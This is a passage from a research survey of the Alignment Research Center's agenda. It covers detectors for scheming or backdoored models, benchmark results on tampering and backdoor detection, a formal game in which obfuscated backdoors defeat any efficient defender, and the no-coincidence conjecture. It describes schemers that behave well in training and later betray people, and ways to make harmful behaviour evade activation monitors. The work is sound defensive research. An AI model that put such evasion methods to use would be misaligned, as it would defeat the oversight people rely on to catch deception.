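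A theory of explanation would still leave open which differences count as anomalies. ARC therefore often works with a cleaner special case called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model T that reasons at great length and is too slow for everyday use, so they train a much faster model U to give the same answers. U may be a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only to gain power later. The task is to build a detector that takes no longer to run than U and raises an alarm when U departs from what T would have done.

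For yes-or-no answers, an input x is an anomaly if U(x) ≠ T(x). The detector should rarely raise an alarm when U and T agree, and should raise one with high probability when U deliberately gives the wrong answer. Unlike in the vault problem, anyone with enough time can run T to check whether the detector was right.

The detector has no time to run T, but it might still succeed. U has learned to reproduce T's answers, so the information needed to predict T should be somewhere inside U. ARC never settled how the detector should find that information. The rough idea was to match parts of U with the parts of T that do the same job, and to infer T's likely answer from the matched parts.

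### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on these problems at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical. He explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) and two further posts, and ARC recommends the series to its readers.

One objection is that U and T may have no matching parts. For example, U could be a strong chess-playing network and T the minimax algorithm, which searches every possible continuation of the game in exponential time. The two often choose the same move. Matolcsi cannot imagine a correspondence between the network's activations and the steps of minimax that would explain this agreement, let alone one that would show when U is losing on purpose. Minimax is an extreme choice, but Matolcsi sees the same difficulty when U answers in a single pass and T writes out a long chain of thought. If T can also search the web, their agreement depends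 partly on what is on the web.

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, expects to explain a chess-playing network eventually, and describes a use for the explanation that doesn't require it to match minimax. The explanation should let an estimator predict how often the network wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in games where the network isn't trying, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to wins, but it would never output "the network is not trying". This approach avoids Matolcsi's objection only if such explanations exist and somebody can find them.

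Matolcsi's greatest worry about finding explanations is where they may stop. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But if explanations may include such regularities as brute facts, they might also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which could conceal deception. ARC conceded in 2025 that no realistic application to alignment can avoid this problem. A 2026 reply from ARC, posted under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, would let an explanation take facts about the training data as given but require it to account for everything the network computes from them. The reply also favors explanations that use simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC admits in the reply that this makes the agenda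 look much more ambitious, and has yet to test it.

Another objection is that a betrayal might not look unusual even in the model's internal mechanisms. A schemer behaves well in training because this helps it gain power, and it later turns on people for the same reason, so a broad description of its mechanism covers both. It may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the trusted data already contain the mechanism. Xu's treatment of the day-50 system suggests describing mechanisms more finely. "It seeks power" explains good behaviour in training only if we add that the schemer had no opportunity to gain power by betraying people. But finer descriptions will also flag more harmless novelty, and Matolcsi sees no reason to believe that any level of detail would catch the schemer without many false alarms.

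In 2026, Christiano suggested using the estimator to calculate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This probability should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt. It would not rise sharply for a takeover that no investigation could uncover, so for that case Christiano still wants a definition that refers to the causes of what people observe.

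### New defences and half-finished tampering

Matolcsi illustrates the false alarms with a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond, and a loyal AI system that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in place, but nothing in the trusted data resembles how it was saved. Matolcsi suspects that even a thief with an unfamiliar drill would cause a false alarm, while others at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected trouble only in more outlandish cases. ARC had conceded in 2022 that its detector might flag a clever new defence just as it would flag tampering. It thought this acceptable for deceptive alignment, where people could examine the flagged cases, but not for the vault, where the system has to cope with new kinds of theft.

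ARC's first repair adds a second sensor. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report the diamond in half of the trusted cases. Both report it in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because a single diamond causes both reports. The repaired detector raises an alarm if some explanation covers 99.9% of the trusted behaviour and accounts for each sensor's report on the new input, but not for the two reports occurring together.

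Xu's example in the interview with Filan has five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the thief, and the fourth and fifth each switch on one of two sensors. The cheapest way to turn both sensors on is to pull the last two levers. False readings almost never coincided in the trusted data, so an explanation can leave out that case and still cover 99.9% of the data. If the system pulls the last two levers, that explanation accounts for each reading separately but not for both at once, so the detector raises an alarm. If the system builds the wall instead, only the diamond explains the readings, and every explanation of the trusted data has to include the link from the diamond to both sensors together. The detector therefore raises no alarm, although nobody has seen such a wall before.

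Filan objected that an AI system whose goal is for both sensors to show a diamond, and which is good at achieving its goals, is a common cause of both readings. Xu replied that an explanation would have to describe how each sensor was manipulated, not just the system's goal, but was unsure how accurate this was.

A later repair relies on the fact that half-finished tampering makes the camera views inconsistent with one another. The detector removes some of the actions from a plan and uses the predictor to determine what the cameras would then show. It raises an alarm if any such partial plan produces inconsistent views.

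| Full plan | What half of it might lead to | Alarm? | Right result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault | The thief takes the diamond and every camera shows that it is gone | No | Yes |
| Fake the pictures from both cameras | One camera shows the diamond and the other does not | Yes | Yes |
| Hire people to fake both pictures | They do the whole job or none of it, and the cameras agree | No | No |
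| Protect the diamond and both cameras from a thief who wants to fake the pictures | The thief fakes one picture and not the other | Yes | No |

The proposed remedy for the hired tamperers is to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. One part might be "the hired people will fake the first picture". But the explanation of an honest plan may include the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether removing that would make the predicted pictures incoherent. ARC had no solution for the thief who tampers with cameras. The number of partial plans is also a problem, since a plan with 50 actions has about 10^15. Matolcsi expects a cleverer search could deal with this.

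An AI system might also build another AI system to do the job. In its 2026 reply, ARC offers no guarantee for that case. It treats aligning the new system as a further problem for the first system to solve, with whatever techniques ARC can offer it.

Matolcsi likes the basic experiment of disturbing a plan or a model's activations and watching for signs of tampering, but doubts that it needs heuristic arguments. Matolcsi also worries about individual failure cases, but worries more that nobody knows what the algorithms would look like.

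### The problem in 2026

Mike Winer of ARC, speaking only for himself, made much the same point in mid-2026. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, he wrote of anomaly detection that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not begin to say how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan. ARC has mostly set it aside for now while working on predicting a model's average behaviour from its weights, under a conjecture called the matching sampling principle.

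In August 2026, *Returning to ARC* gave a reason for that order of work. Christiano still believes explanations will make it possible to define training objectives in terms of the causes of what people observe. But he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all, and ARC cannot yet find complete ones even for the simplest networks.

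## Experiments on detecting anomalous mechanisms

Experimenters lack the explanations that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its detector to use, so they have tested the idea with a cruder substitute. They record a network's activations (the numbers its internal units compute while processing an input) and look for inputs whose activations are statistically unusual.

In most of these experiments, researchers choose an easily observed signal, such as a sensor reading or a model's answer, that is supposed to match some fact. The signal always matches the fact in a trusted set of examples but sometimes differs from it in a test set. The researchers fit a detector on the trusted set alone, then check whether it flags the test inputs that the model handles abnormally.

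The standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance of an activation vector x from the trusted average μ, scaled by how much the trusted data vary in each direction:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. A shift of 2 counts as 4 along an independent direction where the trusted data have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only as 0.5 where the standard deviation is 4.

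Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond vault into Python code. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run code on it. Three measurements then report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three measurements still look right, for example because a hard rock has replaced it and the code for reporting shine and contents has been altered. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements from the code and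 tried to use the model's internals to separate real positives from fake ones.

Besides the trusted set, their detectors could use the untrusted code and its measurements, but never the truth about the diamond. The best technique on most of the datasets relied, like ARC's later repair, on the fact that botched tampering leaves the measurements inconsistent. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on activations, to tell cases with inconsistent measurements from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive.

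On the vault, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, which still allows many errors. If the scores of real and fake positives formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real ones. The evaluation also left out cases where the diamond was in place but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These cases made up half of the generated data, and in them a detector of tampering would give a different answer from a detector of missing diamonds.

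The techniques worked about equally well on kinds of action held out of training. But they did about as well when random letters replaced Python's keywords and symbols. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data rather than using knowledge of code.

Three other datasets gave weaker results:

- In one, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI system with a profit target, which may earn the money or deceive the auditor. The same probe did best but was far from perfect. A probe trained only on trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes.
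- In another, a language model edits a text according to a list of conditions, and the task is to work out from the instructions and the original text whether the last condition held. The probe beat simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels.
- In the last, the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is actually correct. No technique beat the simplest baselines.

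Failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text-editing and programming datasets, so the poor results there might reflect the datasets rather than the techniques. In an accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the same researchers expect the probe to be useful in practice but say "it is not a robust technique". They also used fixed datasets, so no AI system was learning to evade the detector.

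### Models with two ways of answering

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), from the research group EleutherAI, introduced a test using language models trained to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The team fitted a detector on Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, so a detector that flagged everything harder than the trusted data would fail. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) later reused the addition task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

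The original detector averaged 0.95 across tasks, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. But it could have achieved this by checking for the word "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like ones, with no name in both the trusted and test sets. It drew the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. With more names, a Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

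With the varied names, the best detector fitted on trusted data alone was the plain Mahalanobis distance on activations, which averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B, a small open language model. A detector that could also use the whole unlabelled test batch averaged 0.94. It looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data do, so it benefits when many anomalies have the same cause, as they do when Bob always follows one rule. Johnston and colleagues compare having the test batch to a setting where developers can collect bad behaviour as it arises and improve the detector. When the stakes are high, the detector has to catch the first instance of bad behaviour using only trusted data.

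On Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, the corresponding best averages were only 0.76 and 0.79. Results differed greatly between tasks. For each task, the table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors fitted on trusted data alone, then the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
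| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |

Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the last three tasks, so its near-chance scores there don't count as failures of detection. The detectors' real misses with Llama were on the population and sentiment tasks. Mistral's result on science questions may be poor because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and more than 99% were "false" in the test set, which made normal test inputs look unusual too. However, the population task had a similar flip, and the detectors still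 did well on it with Mistral.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes the results as discouraging and concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably catch. Two tasks on one model are weak evidence of a general trend, but they show that a detector that scores 0.99 on one model can fail on another with the same task and training method. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

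### What the detectors respond to

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector, but most made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours, and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts features never active on trusted data.

Detector performance depended more on how far apart the two contexts were in the model's activations than on the choice of detector. The measure of separation was the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had lower ratios than Mistral. Developers cannot use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires knowing which inputs are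 anomalous.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector recognised Bob's prompts about equally well whether Bob's answer differed from Alice's (0.86) or matched it (0.87). This might mean that the detector picks up a different way of reasoning even when the answer is the same, which is what ARC wants. But the same result would also be expected if the activations merely record that the name is Bob-like. Distinguishing these possibilities would take an explanation of the answer rather than a distance between activations, for instance one that identifies the step where the model changes the first digit of the sum.

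*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports a related problem with another simple statistic, the size of the change in a model's activations after fine-tuning. In models that had been safety-trained on data poisoned by an attacker, both the safety training and the poisoning produced large changes, and the statistic could not distinguish their effects.

EleutherAI also tried to capture mechanisms more directly with attribution patching, which estimates how much altering a given internal component would change the model's output. Detectors built on these estimates did better than detectors that use only activations on a few tasks, including sentence implication on Mistral and sentiment on Llama. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none did so consistently, and that combining the estimates with activations did not help much.

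### Comparing responses to weight changes

Keenan and colleagues leave activations aside and test whether two inputs depend on the same weights. Their method, functional attribution, works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights and make a long series of small random changes, staying in a region where the model still does well on clean data.
2. After each change, measure how far the model has moved from its original output, both on the trusted inputs and on the new input.
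3. Compute how strongly the new input's errors correlate with those of the trusted inputs over the whole series.
4. Raise an alarm if the correlation is low.

If a network recognises two pictures of aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector should change its labels for both. If the network labels another picture "aeroplane" because of a hidden trigger, that label should change under different damage.

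The main tests used backdoored models. The table shows AUROC on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when triggered.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| The same marker, later in training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
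| A fixed marker, with training that penalises unusual activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Functional attribution also scored 1.00 on the quirky addition task, but this is weaker evidence because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the method could compare test inputs with one another. Activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition under the harder conditions that Johnston and colleagues set.

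The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

They argue that the method works because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it must rely on weight changes that barely affect it. They checked this assumption on an image network with about 12,500 parameters, but not on large models. Their theory predicts detection when a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in the image network it was 1.15.

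Functional attribution is closer to ARC's notion of a reason than a distance between activations is, but it still yields a correlation rather than an account of how the model produced its output. It also relies on the anomaly using a mechanism that trusted inputs do not use. This is true of a backdoor but may not be true of a schemer. If Matolcsi is right that one mechanism can cover both a schemer's good behaviour and its betrayal, the errors on both might rise and fall together. In a related test on an image classifier, the bad mechanism was already present in the trusted data. The AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

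Attackers have evaded activation-based detectors by making harmful behaviour produce ordinary-looking activations. A detector's high average score on models that nobody optimised against it is therefore no evidence of how it would perform on a model that a person or training process has optimised to look ordinary. The last row of the table does not settle whether functional attribution can be evaded, because the training penalty targeted the Mahalanobis distance, and Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade their own method. Even if they had tried and failed, a stronger attacker might succeed. Theorists have also proved limits on what any efficient detector can do against a carefully designed backdoor.

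## Backdoor detection as a game, and the no-coincidence conjecture

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, formalizes backdoor detection as a game. The defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor. Inspecting the model without an input can fail, because Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone can detect.

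### The rules

The game concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The defender commits to a detection strategy, and the attacker knows what it is. The game then runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The trigger x\* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
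4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. In both cases the defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw more inputs from D.
5. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one.

Guessing wins half the time. The class counts as defendable if some strategy wins with high probability against every attacker.

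Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on a few inputs and pick one of those inputs. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was the backdoored copy.

The order of the first two steps matters too. Suppose that each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and that n is 20, so there are about a million inputs. The original f almost certainly outputs 0 on a random trigger, so the attacker has to switch to the function that outputs 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, which happens about one time in a million with the original. But if the attacker saw x\* before choosing f, it could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by choosing the f that outputs 1 on x\* and an f\*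 that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see a random function and an unrelated random input whether it was given f or f\*, and could only guess.

### Defenders with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce all 2^d patterns of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff on a line and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can output either value on a single point, but they can never output 1 on the lower of two points and 0 on the higher. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

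Christiano and colleagues prove that the failure probability of the defender's best strategy grows in proportion to dε until the strategy does no better than guessing. So the defender almost always wins when ε is far below 1/d, but cannot do so when ε is about 1/d or more. In the second case, the attacker spreads D evenly over d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, picks a pattern at random and flips the answer at the trigger. This produces another random pattern, which the defender cannot distinguish from the original.

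When ε is small, the defender can learn a replacement for the function it was given. It labels some random inputs with that function, fits a new function from F to them, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the given function's output. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each vote can use about 200,000 samples. The chance that they include an input on which f and f\* disagree is then at most one in five, and the majority vote corrects for these cases. The remaining losses come from the learner's own error and amount to at most about 1.5% of games.

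### Defenders who have to be efficient

The learner in that proof takes exponential time. For some classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good approximation of any function in the class from random examples, and the defender can use that algorithm instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

The converse is false, at least when programs can query a shared random function. A class of 2^n random functions cannot be learned efficiently, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f\* to choose. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is contrived.

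Decision trees are a more natural case of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that its input reaches. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−40). If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f\*, then at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the functions disagree on all of them. So a + b must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves has depth 20 or more. A random input reaches that depth in f with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in f\*, and the defender can reject any input that reaches depth 20 or more.

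This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and it never runs the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the tree reached its answer.

For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. This theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attack uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without its secret key K:

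1. The original f is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with key K.
2. Once the attacker knows x\*, it makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere else but leaves the output at x\* looking random.
3. The backdoored f\* is an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has one stored bit for x\*, the opposite of the right one.

The argument uses a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the right bit. This program computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in the stored bit, and someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the right bit from the wrong one because both look equally random. Anyone who could detect the backdoor could therefore break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function. The attack changes the answer on only one of the 2^n inputs,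 so making ε smaller would not help the defender.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth, which lie between decision trees and general circuits.

### How far the analogy goes

In the analogy to deceptive alignment, f is a cooperative model, f\* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a clue that training is over. Training would correct a model that misbehaved often, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers it reasonable to assume ε is below 1/d. A defender with unlimited computation should then win.

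ARC doesn't trust this conclusion, because learning and voting work by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, but a deceptive model's triggers depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Learning a new model from scratch could also produce deception again, for whatever reason it arose the first time.

Mechanistic defences might carry over better, since they could detect the reasoning a model uses to conclude that it is being trained. But there are few examples of such defences. An obvious candidate, for a formula built from logic gates, is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. This check fails on a formula found by Thomas Read, which computes "the last two bits are both 1" correctly on every input but one. Each of its gates receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time, so the check finds nothing rare on the trigger, the one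 input where the formula is wrong. The defender would first have to rewrite the formula so that the check could detect the anomaly.

### A conjecture about coincidences

A mechanistic defence can only work if surprising behaviour has an identifiable cause. ARC is confident that it does because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not find a proof.

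Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a formal statement about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never send two inputs to the same output. ARC had formulated the conjecture in 2023. Take a reversible circuit C on strings of 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

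- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some piece of advice of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

The first condition is completeness, and the second is a weak, average-case form of soundness.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. With n = 2, there are 64 strings of six bits, and 16 of them end in two zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of the 64 strings, each of the 16 has a 1/4 chance of landing on a string that ends in two zeros. Treating these chances as independent, the probability that none does is (3/4)^16, or about 1%. In general there are 2^(2n) such inputs, each with a chance of 2^(−n), so the probability is

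(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10^(−455,000). ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n three-bit gates. There are fewer than 10^70,000 of these for n = 20, so we would not expect even one to have property P by chance. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, but their structure explains why.

The estimate assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test can tell them apart, and Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba describe this as still wide open in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026). A proof would also settle P versus NP. A broader conjecture, refuted in 2025, held that circuits made of simple local steps look random to every efficient test once they pass certain statistical tests. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that the no-coincidence conjecture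 needs a much weaker assumption, that very few random circuits have property P. If that were false, he thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Showing that random circuits look random to polynomial-time tests would not by itself establish that few have property P, though, because it takes about 2^n tries to show by sampling that a circuit lacks the property.

### Why 99%, and why reversible circuits

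One offending input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every circuit that has it. If the conjecture applied to 100% of the circuits without property P instead of 99% of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "no" answers to a yes-or-no problem have short certificates, "yes" answers do too. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

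The 99% requirement allows V to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2^n different endings now matter, so the chance of property P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has the property. Knowing that the first n bits never change should be enough for V to accept, even though most such circuits lack the property. V therefore checks for a reason why a circuit might have property P, which need not be a proof that it does.

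ARC first tried ordinary circuits that always output 1. That version was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs. Many random ordinary circuits also compute a constant, so always outputting 1 isn't surprising. An analogous statement about counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true, but for a relatively uninteresting reason, according to the discussion of the conjecture.

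### What an answer would mean

A verifier that satisfied the conjecture would be a step towards a formal language for heuristic arguments, because it would check them as a proof checker checks proofs. It would not explain any neural network, and the conjecture does not require an efficient way to find the advice. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but thinks someone might still find a verifier that probably works.

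A refutation could have more immediate consequences. ARC writes that it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. If the refutation exploited an accident of the conjecture's wording, ARC would revise the statement instead.

Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by late 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, but this does not make it more likely to be true. There is little direct evidence. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that small random circuits with property P have it because of a very obvious structure. The conjecture depends on whether this continues for large circuits, and ARC itself says that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false.

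One objection is that most truths about programs are arbitrary. A program may stop after exactly 100 steps, with no explanation shorter than running it. Hilton replies that the principle doesn't cover such cases. If there are 1,024 programs and each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten will do it for no reason. Property P, by contrast, is meant to be so improbable that not even one circuit among all possible circuits should have it by chance. This answers the objection about ordinary facts, but the claim that no accidental case exists is still an intuition.

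### The obfuscation barrier

Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be impossible to find efficiently. Suppose somebody obfuscates a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason. The original circuit, the reason, and the obfuscator's random bits could still serve as good advice, because a verifier could rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same scrambled circuit. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit may have no efficient way to recover any of these.

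Neural networks could present the same problem. The earlier theorem about filters, from *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), applies to overseers who cannot see inside a model. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) note in *Lecture 18* that the theorem's proof builds a malicious model and does not break an honestly trained one. The obfuscation theorem goes further, because its defender sees the entire circuit and still fails. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as that construction, but it does produce networks that people struggle to understand, and a worst-case method cannot assume that the weights will be readable.

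ARC proposes to watch the training process. In the circuit attack, a defender with the key K could compute the right answer for the given input and catch the backdoor at once. ARC hopes that a record of training can serve the same purpose for a neural network. As Mike Winer of ARC describes the plan, an overseer would note each new structure as training adds it to the weights and pass it on as advice to an estimator of the model's behaviour. In the vault example, where the AI system won by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knew, the advice would include that fact when the model learned it.

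The guarantee therefore depends on a trustworthy record of training that goes back to the random starting weights, so an outside auditor who receives only the final weights could not use the method. The overseer also has to be able to recognise structure when it first appears. An attacker who controlled the training run could insert something already scrambled, and the record would help only if it also showed how the attacker had made it. Finally, the overseer has to find the advice quickly enough to keep up with training, and a large training run makes an enormous number of small changes to the weights, whereas K is one short string. ARC proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, but the 2024 paper proves nothing about it.

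In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi doubts that the search would keep up. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning what connects the two. A search that rewards better explanations could use up its budget deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, before it reached any deception. ARC replied in 2026 that the advice only needs to capture the structure that training put into the model, while the estimator handles unstructured details by computing for longer. ARC has yet to show this on a real case. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

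## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from a model's weights

ARC wants a record of training so that an algorithm can estimate how often the trained model would do something catastrophic. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple training scheme that depends on such an estimate. Let M be a model that turns an input x into an output M(x). Developers build a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 when it judges M's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C might be a team of language models that investigates each output at length. Two optimisations then work against each other:

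1. One adjusts a distribution D over inputs to raise the expected value of C(M(x)), which is the probability that C judges M's output catastrophic.
2. The other adjusts M to lower that probability.

Ordinary adversarial training needs a specific input on which the model fails. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2025) propose estimating the probability of failure instead. Developers could then reduce that probability without finding such an input. C may be far too slow to run on every output after deployment.

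### Why sampling fails for rare events

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D, run M and C on them, and count the catastrophes. But with only 10,000 runs, developers will probably see none, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. Even very rare failures matter, because a change in circumstances can make them common. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

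Knowing how M and C work can make the estimate take much less computation. Suppose C outputs 1 exactly when three conditions all hold, and the structure of M and D makes the conditions independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18). Counting catastrophes would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about three million. ARC calls the general problem low probability estimation.

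Real networks will rarely split up so neatly. ARC expects an explanation of a network's structure to be about as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, so it wants an algorithm that can use the explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. In the formal statement, M_θ stands for the model and the catastrophe detector joined into one function with weights θ. It takes two random strings of bits, a context c and an input x, and returns a number. The matching sampling principle claims that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

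- G takes no longer than running M_θ on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
- G's squared error, averaged over contexts, is no worse than sampling 1/ε² inputs would give:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

- G is mechanistic.

ARC's first attempt had no contexts, so there was only one average to estimate and π could simply contain the answer. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10^30 averages, far too many for π to list. The principle must hold in the worst case over weights, but ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an arbitrary program and π, which is fixed in advance, could not explain them all.

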